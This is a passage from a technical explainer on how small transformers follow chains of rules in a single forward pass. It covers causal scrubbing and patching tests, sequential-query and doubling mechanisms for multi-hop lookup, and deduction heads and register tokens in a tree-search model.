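The query still encodes A, but it now matches the first position, where the value is D. The model should therefore write D, and logit(B) − logit(D) should change from positive to negative. Neither puzzle leads to D on its own, so the patch can't produce D just by carrying over the other puzzle's answer. If the keys stay in place, the model should continue from D and write A>D, D>E, E>F, followed by a 1. That verdict would be correct even though A>D is not a listed rule.

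If the model still writes B, then either it reaches B by another route or the match does not depend on these keys. If several letters become more likely together, the keys probably contain more than one letter's identity. As a control, one would swap E>F and D>E instead and patch their keys in the same way. The model should then still write B.

### Causal scrubbing

Patching shows that an activation matters for a particular answer. Causal scrubbing tests what the activation represents. Suppose the first layer's output at the arrow in "A>" represents only the letter A. Then one should be able to replace it with the output from any other puzzle in which the model has written A at the same place, even if all the other letters and rules are different. Brinkmann and colleagues measure how much of the model's performance survives such replacements:

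L_CS = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A value of 1 means that the replacements did not increase the loss, which is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

In the implication puzzles, one would have to choose the output positions carefully. With 28 tokens, L_random is ln 28, or about 3.33. An answer with five rules has 21 characters, and ten of them are arrows, commas and a dash, which the model can predict from position alone. Consider a scrubbed model that gets these ten right but guesses the ten letters from the alphabet of twenty and the verdict from two options. Its average loss is

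(10 ln 20 + ln 2) / 21 ≈ 1.46

If the intact model has a loss near zero, L_CS is about 0.56. The model would then seem to keep more than half of its performance even though it no longer followed any rules. The loss should therefore be computed only on the letters and the verdict, either together or separately.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A complete circuit should be necessary, meaning that the behavior disappears without it, and sufficient, meaning that the behavior survives when everything else has corrupted activations. Barez and colleagues estimate that published circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of a behavior and are seldom necessary, sufficient and small all at once.

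Testing whole components would reveal little about the two-layer model. It has only two attention heads, and both help complete a rule and find the next one. Removing either would presumably ruin the answer, and keeping both means keeping the entire network apart from the embeddings. The claims are about links between particular positions, so a test would have to cut or preserve individual links, such as those that copy a letter to the next comma. If those links are cut, the model should still complete the first rule but fail to find the next one.

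*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that coarse tests can greatly overstate a circuit's accuracy, even in much larger models. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, a circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but that circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent across examples.

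How researchers remove a component also matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Zeros can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so replacement is usually safer, though this depends on which other inputs researchers choose.

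### Statistical tests of circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict tests to six known circuits. Researchers had written two of the circuits into transformers by hand and discovered the other four in trained transformers.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on random examples. If the two are equivalent, the circuit should do better about half the time. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance still depends statistically on the full model's. To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and compared the effect of removing one of them with the effect of removing a real connection.

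Both hand-written circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, the induction circuit did best, passing independence and minimality but not equivalence. A circuit that completes Python documentation passed only minimality, and two circuits from GPT-2 passed none. About half of the connections in one of the GPT-2 circuits could be removed without making it less faithful to the model.

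The equivalence test is strict because it counts how often the circuit or the full model does better and ignores by how much. A circuit that always gave the right token a probability of 0.998 where the full model gave 0.999 would fail. Passing is not conclusive either, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not refute the hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not examine how often the tests miss a real discrepancy. Still, the result is encouraging for the two-layer model, whose circuit is built from the same kind of mechanism. The tests would apply directly to that model if one defined its circuit by links between positions.

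### Whether a circuit is unique

More than one circuit might pass every causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. In such networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

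XOR is an extreme case because its four possible inputs leave much room for different explanations. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. An implication puzzle requires about twenty correct characters, and there are billions of such puzzles, so the behavior constrains the explanation far more. The two-layer model also has no MLPs, where alternative computations could otherwise go unnoticed. These differences don't guarantee a unique explanation, and nobody can enumerate the alternatives in a network with 144,384 parameters.

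Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the typical induction-head task of continuing a repeated sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and obtained 75 circuits with different connections. Yet circuits found with rare tokens also worked for common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same method did detect a difference in small transformers trained to switch between two distinct mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports circuits that differed in function as well as structure, so structural differences are not always harmless.

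Rival explanations may also be less common when a model is less uncertain. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models and found more alternatives where the model was uncertain. If the same is true of attention links, the two-layer model may have fewer rival explanations, since it solves nearly all its puzzles.

The most plausible rival explanation concerns the comma. To find the rule that begins with B, the model may identify the right B by the trace of a comma or by the letter's position in the prompt. Both explanations predict the same answer to every ordinary puzzle, because rules always begin at the same positions. An intervention could distinguish them by removing the comma's direction from the keys while leaving position and letter intact. If the model then failed to distinguish the B that begins a rule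 from the B that ends one, this would indicate that it relies on the comma.

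## Following several rules in a single forward pass

A model that has written "A>B," can read B back from its own output. In vertical reasoning it has to find B, keep it in the residual stream and use it for another lookup, all before it produces its first token.

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest case, a chain of two rules such as A>B and B>C. It calls A the source, B the bridge and C the end. Each prompt contains five chains, written as pairs of symbols without arrows, so the ten rules take 20 tokens. The source of one chain follows as the query, and the model must answer with the end of that chain. The rules of different chains are interleaved at random, but within a chain A>B always comes before B>C. Each prompt uses 15 of 30 possible symbols and assigns them afresh, so memorizing which symbols go together does not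 help the model.

The network has three layers with one attention head each. Guo and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps, using 512 new prompts per step, until it was almost perfect. It also has MLPs, but skipping them hardly changed its accuracy at any stage of training, so the explanation can focus on attention.

### The sequential query mechanism

A shorter prompt with two chains is enough to show how the trained model works:

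A B K L B C L M A

The rules are A>B, K>L, B>C and L>M, the query is A, and the answer should be C.

In the first layer, the tail of each rule attends to the position before it and copies the head of the rule. The second position then holds B and a copy of A, and the sixth holds C and a copy of B. In the second layer, the query A matches the copy of A at the second position and retrieves B. These two layers form an ordinary induction head. In the third layer, the query encodes the retrieved B, so it matches the copy of B at the sixth position and retrieves C.

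| | Second position | Sixth position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | B | C | A |
| After layer 1 | B, copy of A | C, copy of B | A |
| After layer 2 | B, copy of A | C, copy of B | A, retrieved B |
| After layer 3 | B, copy of A | C, copy of B | A, retrieved B and C |

The last position still holds A when the third layer begins. If the third layer used A for its query, it would find the second position and retrieve B again, so it has to distinguish the retrieved symbol from the original one. Guo and colleagues found that the values retrieved by attention are almost orthogonal to the token embeddings, with a cosine similarity below 1/√256, or about 0.06, the typical size for two random 256-dimensional vectors. A query matrix can therefore pick out the retrieved symbol and ignore the embedding.

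Each further rule needs another layer, so a chain of k rules takes k + 1 layers. The evidence for the mechanism is mainly attention maps and the logit lens. Nearly all of the attention in the maps is on the expected positions, but Guo and colleagues did not patch the queries or keys to confirm what they encode.

### Guessing among the ends

In roughly the first 400 steps, before it learned this mechanism, the model learned to answer with one of the five ends but gave the right one no more probability than the others. Around step 800, its accuracy rose abruptly towards 100 percent.

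Guessing evenly among the five ends gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, compared with ln 30, or 3.40, for guessing evenly among 30 symbols. To guess among the ends, the model only has to distinguish them from bridges and sources, which it can do by counting. An end occurs once, as a tail, while a bridge occurs once as a tail and once as a head. If every tail adds one point to a symbol's score and every head subtracts one, ends score one and bridges score zero.

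The network does something close to this. In the second layer, each tail attends equally to the heads of all rules so far. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the tails. Each tail's value raises the score of its own symbol and lowers the scores of the heads it attended to. In the example, the tail B in A>B raises B's score, and the tails C and M lower it because both come after the head of B>C.

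Guo and colleagues measured these contributions by applying the logit lens to the values of the end symbols.

| Training step | Effect on the end itself | Effect on earlier bridges | Effect on later bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 7.14 | −1.55 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 11.50 | −4.80 | −0.05 |

The values have no effect on bridges that come later in the prompt, so the model is responding to the prompt and has not simply memorized which symbols to suppress. At step 400, a single end removes only about a fifth of what a symbol contributes to its own score, assuming that bridges promote themselves as strongly as ends do. Several positions therefore have to contribute before a bridge disappears, and bridges whose second rule comes late in the prompt are probably suppressed least.

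Guo and colleagues say the first layer copies heads into tails from the start, but their attention maps for step 400 show it attending evenly to all earlier tokens. The guessing mechanism does not need the copies, because heads and tails alternate and position alone distinguishes them. The copying therefore probably developed later, with the rest of the sequential query mechanism.

### The three-parameter model

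Guo and colleagues had two hypotheses about the training curve. They thought that the formation of the guessing mechanism caused the slow early phase and that the formation of the sequential query mechanism caused the jump. To test this, they wrote down a model that contains only the sequential query mechanism and has three parameters, one for each layer. It uses a simplified softmax in which one position with score u competes with M positions that score zero:

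S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

The parameters α, β and γ determine three attention weights:

w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(β w₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γ w₁ w₂, 2N)

Here w₁ is the strength of the copying in the first layer, w₂ is the weight on the bridge in the second, w₃ is the weight on the end in the third, and N sets the number of competing positions. The second layer can only match a copy as strong as the first layer has made it, so β is multiplied by w₁. The third layer compares the retrieved bridge with the copied bridge, so γ is multiplied by both weights. The loss is

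−log S(30 w₃, 30)

where the first 30 is a fixed strength for the output and the second is the size of the vocabulary.

When Guo and colleagues trained this model by gradient descent, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then dropped suddenly as all three parameters changed together. This is unsurprising given the equations, because no layer helps much until the other two work. If γ is zero, small changes in α and β don't affect the loss, and as long as w₁ and w₂ are small, γ hardly affects it either.

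This supports the second hypothesis well, since it shows that the sequential query mechanism can produce a sudden drop without an earlier guessing stage. The support for the first hypothesis is much weaker, although Guo and colleagues consider both confirmed. The small model also has a long delay, but its loss does not improve early. Guessing therefore explains why the transformer improved before the jump, but it need not be the reason the jump took 800 steps. (The step counts of the two models are not comparable, because Guo and colleagues trained the transformer with a different optimizer.) The small model also cannot explain why the transformer learned this mechanism rather than another, because the small model contains only this one. A more direct test would prevent the transformer from attending evenly to all the tails during training and see whether the jump came earlier or later.

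### Distracting chains in pretrained models

A model that guesses among the ends of the chains should do well when the prompt contains only one chain. Guo and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model from 2023, on six kinds of two-step inference with randomly chosen names. In one, the prompt names a man, his son and his son's child, and the model has to say whose grandfather the man is. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the right answer. With more chains, the model still gave the right end about the same probability as each wrong one.

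They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts that each contained one distracting chain. Afterwards it answered correctly with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. Guo and colleagues had predicted this because the sequential query mechanism works the same way for any number of chains. The successful prediction supports their account, but the experiment measured only outputs. Other mechanisms that select the right chain would generalize too, and an even split between two ends does not show that Llama-2 cancels out the bridges as the small model does.

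Slightly newer models gave mixed results. With one distracting chain, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama-2. With more distracting chains, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B put more probability on the correct end of the chain, while OLMo-7B put less.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on a chain of four rules mixed with up to 128 irrelevant ones. Nine never fell below 95 percent accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 90 percent with 32 irrelevant rules, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65 percent with 64. Without irrelevant rules, most of the models reliably followed a chain of 128 rules.

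These figures probably overstate how well the models deduce. The right answer in all these tests was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would have scored perfectly. When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain, the models without special training in reasoning nearly always failed to give the expected answer, "Indeterminate", and usually still answered "True". The irrelevant rules were single rules that led nowhere, so the models never had to choose between two complete chains. And the reasoning models could write out thousands of tokens before answering, so their results don't show what a model can do in a single forward pass.

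*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models still lose accuracy when the prompt contains distractors such as irrelevant documents or conversations, and tests better prompts and additional training as remedies. However, this is a problem of finding relevant text, which may have little to do with following the wrong chain.

### Joining rules before the query arrives

The sequential query mechanism starts from the query and follows one rule at a time. A network could instead join the rules to each other first, which Guo and colleagues call the double induction head mechanism.

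Its first layer is the same, so in the example the sixth position holds C and a copy of B. In the second layer, this position uses its copy of B as a query, which matches the B at the second position and retrieves the A stored there. The sixth position now holds C and the information that A leads to C. In the third layer, the query A matches this information and retrieves C directly.

For two rules, this takes three layers, the same number as the sequential query mechanism. The number of layers differs for longer chains, because joined rules can be joined again. Two chains of two rules form a chain of four, two chains of four form a chain of eight, and so on.

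| Rules in the chain | Layers, one rule at a time | Layers, by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

Doubling has the disadvantage of depending on the order of the rules. Because of the causal mask, the position of C can retrieve A only if the rule A>B comes earlier in the prompt, as it always does in Guo and colleagues' prompts. In a shuffled list, about half of the pairs of neighboring rules in the chain are in the wrong order. The network would then have to join some pairs in the opposite direction, at the position of B, or leave the joining to later positions. The sequential query mechanism avoids this problem because it does all its searching from the last position, which can attend to every rule.

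### The k-hop induction task

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that doubling works for a task called k-hop induction. One hop is what an induction head does: find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and move to the symbol after it. The next hop starts from there and again goes backwards. Take their example

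b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last symbol is a. The previous a is the sixth symbol, and b follows it. The most recent b before that one is the fourth symbol, and c follows it. The answer is therefore b for one hop and c for two hops.

An implication puzzle becomes a k-hop task if its rules appear in reverse order. The chain from A to I, for instance, has eight rules:

H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B A

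From the last A, the first hop leads to the B in "A B", the second to the C in "B C", and the eighth to I. The construction of Sanford and colleagues solves this in five layers. The first two layers form an ordinary induction head, but one that works at every position and retrieves the location of the next symbol as well as its identity. In each later layer, every position attends to the location it has stored and retrieves the location stored there. This doubles the number of hops:

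| After layer | What the positions have stored |
|---|---|
| 2 | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→G, G→H, H→I |
| 3 | A→C, B→D, C→E, D→F, E→G, F→H, G→I |
| 4 | A→E, B→F, C→G, D→H, E→I |
| 5 | A→I |

Reaching the answer takes seven joins, the same number as following the rules in order, but four happen in the third layer, two in the fourth and the last in the fifth. If the number of hops is not a power of two, each position also stores a second location, which it moves only in some of the layers. For eleven hops, the second location moves in jumps of one, two and eight.

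To attend to a stored location p among N positions, the network can use the query (cos 2πp/N, sin 2πp/N) and give position j the key (cos 2πj/N, sin 2πj/N). Their dot product is cos(2π(p − j)/N), which is 1 only if j = p. With 100 positions, it is still 0.998 for the positions next to p, so the network has to multiply the scores by a large factor to make the softmax select the right one.

In general, the construction takes ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. One attention head per layer is enough, and the embedding dimension does not grow with the length of the text. As in the earlier theorem on one-layer transformers, queries, keys and values can be arbitrary functions of a position's content.

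### Reachability by repeated squaring

Doubling is an old trick from graph algorithms. Let M be a table with a row and a column for every letter, with a 1 in row X and column Y if the list contains the rule X>Y and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying M by itself gives

(M²)_XY = Σ_Z M_XZ M_ZY

The sum counts the letters Z for which X>Z and Z>Y are both in the list, so M² records what follows in exactly two steps. Squaring twice more gives M⁴ and then M⁸, whose entry in row A and column I is 1 for the chain above. Following the rules one at a time corresponds to multiplying a vector that marks only A by M eight times.

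The number of steps is not known in advance in most puzzles. One can deal with this by adding the identity matrix, which lets a letter stay where it is:

R = (Id + M)^(2^r)

An entry of R is positive exactly when a chain of at most 2^r rules leads from one letter to the other. With twenty letters, a path without repetitions has at most 19 rules, so five squarings are enough to answer every question.

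If each letter begins at most one rule, every row of M has at most one 1, and each position needs to store only one location. Where chains branch, a position has to store a set of letters. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, constructed a transformer that does this with vectors whose size grows in proportion to the number of letters. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, so seven layers are enough for 17 steps. It uses this lookahead to choose its next move in a search that it writes out.

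### Whether fewer layers would do

According to Sanford and colleagues, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to log k, but their proof depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, an unproven assumption from the theory of parallel computing. The conjecture concerns many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds to process an input too large for any one of them. Suppose the input is a list of connections that form either one ring of n points or two rings of n/2 points. The conjecture is that no method can tell the two cases apart in fewer rounds than some constant times log n.

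Sanford and colleagues showed that such machines can imitate a narrow transformer, using a fixed number of rounds for each layer. They then translated the ring problem into k-hop induction by turning each connection into a short string in which two hops lead from one point to the other. This means k hops cross k/2 connections, which leads back to the start in a ring of k/2 points and to the opposite side in a ring of k points. A narrow transformer that solved the k-hop task in very few layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

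*Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) describes an equivalent form of the conjecture, which is that some problem an ordinary computer can solve with very little memory requires at least logarithmically many rounds in this parallel setting. Theorists consider this plausible but have found such lower bounds very hard to prove.

Even if the conjecture is true, the bound does not apply to small puzzles, because it concerns chains that grow with the length of the text and transformers whose width stays well below the length of the chain. A network with 128 dimensions that processes a text of 100 tokens could in principle gather the whole text at one position and do the remaining computation in an MLP.

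### What training finds

Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on texts of 100 symbols, with up to 16 hops. The model with two layers could only do one hop. Each additional layer doubled the largest number of hops a model could do with a small error, reaching 16 with six layers. Doubling the width helped about as much as adding one layer, but added many more parameters.

The attention maps of the six-layer model suggest that it learned to double. On one input with 16 hops, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to the location one hop away. In the remaining layers, the clearest attention heads corresponded to jumps of one, two, three and eight hops. The construction would have one, two, four and eight. This is a striking resemblance, and further comparisons of attention maps with partial solutions supported it, but without interventions it remains unclear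 how the model uses the jump of three. (The tree-searching transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues also works on several parts of a path in parallel.)

Other models with enough layers did not learn to double. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a model with twelve layers and one attention head per layer on chains of one to four letter pairs. The model followed one pair per layer and used the remaining layers to pass on the result. It learned all four chain lengths at nearly the same time, and handled longer texts much better than a model trained on a similar task that required counting positions.

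That model did not need to double, since twelve layers are plenty for four steps. Doubling would not have saved layers in Guo and colleagues' model either, because the two mechanisms take the same number there. Training rewards correct answers, regardless of how many layers go unused. Sanford and colleagues' six-layer model, however, could not have followed 16 hops at one hop per layer. Models probably learn to double mainly when they have too few layers to take one step at a time, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

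Training may fail to find doubling even when nothing else would work. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, analyzed a task in which the model applies k permutations given in the prompt, alternating with k hidden ones that it must learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this exactly. A number of examples roughly proportional to k would be enough, in principle, to identify the hidden permutations. But if all the examples have the full length k, any method that learns from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does, needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k.

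Learning from long examples alone is hard because a model that has learned all but one of the hidden permutations still predicts the answer no better than chance, so the training signal does not reflect its progress. Adding examples with fewer steps solves this problem. Wang and colleagues proved that the training required then grows only polynomially with the number of steps, whether the short examples come first or are mixed in with the long ones. In one of their experiments, a standard transformer failed to learn four-step compositions from four-step examples alone, but succeeded when the data also included one-step and two-step examples.

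The exponential bound does not carry over directly to implication puzzles, where the prompt contains all the rules. Guo and colleagues' model learned from two-rule chains alone, after a delay. But the three-parameter model has a mild form of the same problem, because each layer is of little use until the others work. Sanford and colleagues' data included every number of hops from zero to 16, which may have been essential to their success.

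Short examples are not always enough. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions that required two, three or four steps. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and starting with easier questions reduced this growth but did not eliminate it. The number of layers needed grew linearly, and Yao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why this growth is necessary on their task. Evidently, then, an added layer cannot double the number of steps for every kind of multi-step question. It can on the k-hop task, but the three-layer model's error there still rose rapidly beyond two hops, even though the model had short examples and, by the theorem, enough layers for three hops.

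## Searching backwards from the goal through a tree of rules

Most of the models in the previous section followed chains in which each symbol led to only one other. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a small transformer that handles branching rules by working backwards from the goal.

Their puzzles are trees with 16 numbered nodes. A link such as 4>8 makes 4 the parent of 8, and one can read it as the rule that 4 implies 8. Each node has at most two children, and every node except the root has exactly one parent. The prompt lists the 15 links in random order, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, which is a node without children, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. Maltoni and Ferrara, who repeated the experiment, give this example:

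11>7, 8>2, 12>3, 11>15, 6>14, 4>8, 10>12, 15>6, 2>5, 4>13, 12>0, 6>1, 8>11, 5>9, 13>10. Goal: 9. Root: 4.

The answer is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9.

Someone who starts at 4 has to choose between 8 and 13. Both have children, and ruling out 13 means following it through 10 and 12 to the leaves 3 and 0. At 8 there is another choice, between 2 and 11. Someone who starts at 9 never has to choose, because the only link into 9 comes from 5 and the only link into 5 comes from 2. Two more steps lead through 8 to 4, and reversing the order of the nodes gives the path 4 → 8 → 2 → 5 → 9.

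However, the model has to write the path from the top, so the hardest step comes first. To write 8 rather than 13, it must already have connected 9 to 8, without any written steps to help. The search for the first node is therefore vertical reasoning, even though the output lists every node on the path.

The transformer has 1.2 million parameters, 128 dimensions and six layers, each with one attention head and an MLP. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees and report that it solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

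### Deduction heads

The first layer prepares the search in two ways. At the position of each child, it adds a copy of the parent, so the position of 9 in 5>9 holds both 9 and 5. At the last position of the prompt, which holds the root, it adds a copy of the goal. From then on, each layer climbs one link:

| Layer | Node added at the last position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | the goal in the prompt |
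| 2 | 5 | 5>9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2>5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8>2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4>8 |

(A caption in Maltoni and Ferrara's paper misprints the first of these links as 4>9 instead of 5>9.) The fifth layer reaches the root, so the model should write 8. The sixth layer has no link left to climb, and Brinkmann and colleagues found that in such cases its head stops behaving like the others. They say less about how the network picks 8 from the five nodes it has collected.

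They call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. An induction head continues [A][B]...[A] with B, while a deduction head continues [A][B]...[B] with A. Both can use the position that holds B and a copy of A. The induction head matches the copy of A and retrieves B, and the deduction head matches B and retrieves the copy of A.

Brinkmann and colleagues classify this as key composition, the arrangement in ordinary induction heads. That label seems wrong for the second layer, where the key is the child's own embedding. The first layer supplies the goal that the query encodes and the parent that the head retrieves.

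A query for 5 should match the 5 in 2>5 and not the 5 in 5>9. The prompt format makes this easy because every node has one token as a parent and another as a child. But the network has to learn which tokens belong to the same node, since the head retrieves 5 as a parent and must then look for 5 as a child.

After the model writes 8, the first layer copies the goal to the new last position and the climb starts again. Each new climb is one link shorter, so the model needs its full reach only near the beginning of a path.

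### Evidence for the climb

After the first layer, the probes described earlier recovered links perfectly from the child's position, but their F1 score was only 0.19 at the parent's position, as expected with a causal mask. Another probe recovered the goal from the positions on the written path. Its score rose from 0.03 before the first layer to 1.00 after it.

Causal scrubbing provides much stronger evidence. If the account is right, the output of the head in layer 4 represents only the node three links above the goal, which is 8 in the example. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at that distance above the goal. The model performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five links.

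Five deduction heads can climb at most five links. On longer paths, the account still described the heads in the first four layers well. But replacing the outputs of the last two heads made the model confidently choose wrong nodes, so those heads must do something else on long paths.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled links but analyzed it only on lists that began with the links near the leaves and ended with those at the root. The order hardly matters for the climb itself, since the last position can attend to every link. It matters more for partial paths that the model builds at earlier positions, because the causal mask hides later links. Their preliminary observations on other orders suggested similar mechanisms at different positions.

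### Register tokens

A tree with 16 nodes can have a path of up to 15 links. One of the examples that Brinkmann and colleagues print has a path of nine:

9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11

The root is 9 and the goal is 11. One of the root's children, 7, leads to a different leaf. If the model searches five steps up from 11, it reaches 15, which is not far enough to determine whether it should write 1 or 7.

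The model can trace longer paths by climbing from several nodes in parallel. It does this at register tokens, positions that hold no information the model still needs. Some, such as commas, never held anything useful. Others held a parent that the first layer has already copied to the child's position. The first layer puts a node into each register, and the deduction heads climb from that node just as they climb from the goal. If a register's partial path starts at a node that the last position has already reached, the last position can copy the whole partial path at once, which Brinkmann and colleagues call path merging.

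With two well-placed registers, six layers could cover all nine links:

| Layer | Last position | Register starting at 6 | Register starting at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | copies 0, 15 and 13 | | |
| 6 | copies 5, 1 and 9 | | |

The last position now holds the complete path, and the model can write 1.

This table shows an idealized case, because the starting points do not depend on the goal. Most registers come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents the goal from influencing them. Across 1,000 trees, a given register usually started from the same node. The register at position 36, for instance, mostly started from node 6. It used another node if 6 had not yet appeared as a parent, either because its link came later or because 6 was a leaf. The weights produce this pattern by making the positional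 vector at each register give a high attention score to particular nodes. The model therefore computes several partial paths for every tree, and some of them turn out to be useful.

To check what the registers hold, Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention patterns to work out which partial path each register should contain after the fourth layer, then trained a probe to predict the links in that path. The probe reached an F1 score of 92.82 percent.

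Brinkmann and colleagues then used patching to test whether the model relies on these paths. In ten runs of 1,000 samples each, they replaced the contents of the registers after the fourth layer with those from other trees. This had no effect on the model's choice of the next node when the goal was up to four links away, and very little effect at five. Beyond five links, it significantly reduced the model's preference for the right node. The registers therefore matter when the model has too few layers to climb all the way up from the goal, although its choices did not depend on them entirely.

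### One-step look-ahead

The last two layers also use a simpler method, which favors children of the current node that have children of their own. Rejecting a leaf other than the goal is always correct, because such a leaf cannot lie on the path. If both children have children, however, this one-step look-ahead is no better than guessing.

The two heads implement it by counting. They attend to the child's position in every link except those that start at the current node. Each of these links raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, and every node already on the written path has its own score lowered. Suppose that each change is worth one point and the model is at node 4 in the first example:

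| Node | Links that raise its score | Links that lower its score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8>2, 8>11 | none | +2 |
| 13 | 13>10 | none | +1 |
| 2 | 2>5 | 8>2 | 0 |
| 9 | none | 5>9 | −1 |
| 11 | 11>7, 11>15 | 8>11 | +1 |

The children of 4 score well because the heads leave out 4>8 and 4>13, which would have lowered their scores. Elsewhere in the tree, nodes with one child come out at zero and leaves come out below zero. The count is only rough, since 11 gets as many points as 13 without being a child of 4. (The three-layer model of Guo and colleagues did something similar with the signs reversed when it guessed among the ends of its chains.)

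This crude method works well on the longest paths, which may explain why it survives in a model that can also climb trees. A path of 13 links uses 14 of the 16 nodes, so only two remain for side branches, and the wrong child at a fork is usually a leaf. The method is much less useful at medium distances. In the nine-link example, both children of the root have one child each, so the count gives them equal scores and the model can choose correctly only by using the registers.

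Probes support this account. They could not recover the children of the current node after the fourth layer, but their F1 score rose to about 48 percent after the fifth and 98 percent after the sixth. Probes for whether these children were leaves reached about 50 and 96 percent after the same two layers.

Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated the causal scrubbing on all path lengths, but left intact the information that the last two heads retrieved from registers and from the children's positions. The model kept most of its performance. This result shows where the remaining information comes from, but it is a lenient test of how the heads use it, because the children's positions hold every link in the tree and the heads could have used that information in many other ways.

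### The replication and the open question

Maltoni and Ferrara started from the published code and data and made three changes. They found that the code measured accuracy by token, although Brinkmann and colleagues describe their figure as the share of complete paths. Counting tokens is more lenient because a path with one wrong node still earns credit for the others, so Maltoni and Ferrara counted a path as correct only if every node was right. They also removed a bias in how the program generated trees, and gave each node a single token instead of separate ones for parent and child.

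After these changes, a model of the same size solved 99.9 percent of the trees in both the training and validation sets after about 50 passes through the data. The original result therefore does not depend on the lenient measure, the bias or the special tokens. With only one token per node, the network evidently learned to tell parents from children by their place in the pair. Maltoni and Ferrara also report that their experiments confirmed the original findings about the mechanism. However, they used passive methods, which support the account of the circuit less strongly than a second round of scrubbing and patching would have.

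They point out that nobody has explained the circuit for path merging. Brinkmann and colleagues showed that partial paths exist in the registers and affect the answer on long paths. They did not show how the last position finds a register whose path connects to its own, or how it copies several linked nodes without losing their order. In each of the last two layers, a single head has to both merge paths and look ahead, and the MLPs make it hard to trace how heads in different layers work together. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the merging may resemble repeated squaring, in which case six layers would be more than enough to connect 15 links, but they did not test this.

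### Merging at every node

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found path merging in a model trained on a harder problem. Their graphs have no cycles, but a node can have several parents, so a search can branch both forwards and backwards. Given a start and a goal, the model only has to name the next node on a path between them. They also trained models on the same problem in words, with rules of the form "if Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went much the same way.

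Their main model has six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask, so every position can use information from the whole prompt. They generated training graphs so that simple heuristics were useless and searches of all lengths were equally common. The trained model was almost perfect on new graphs from this generator and from two others.

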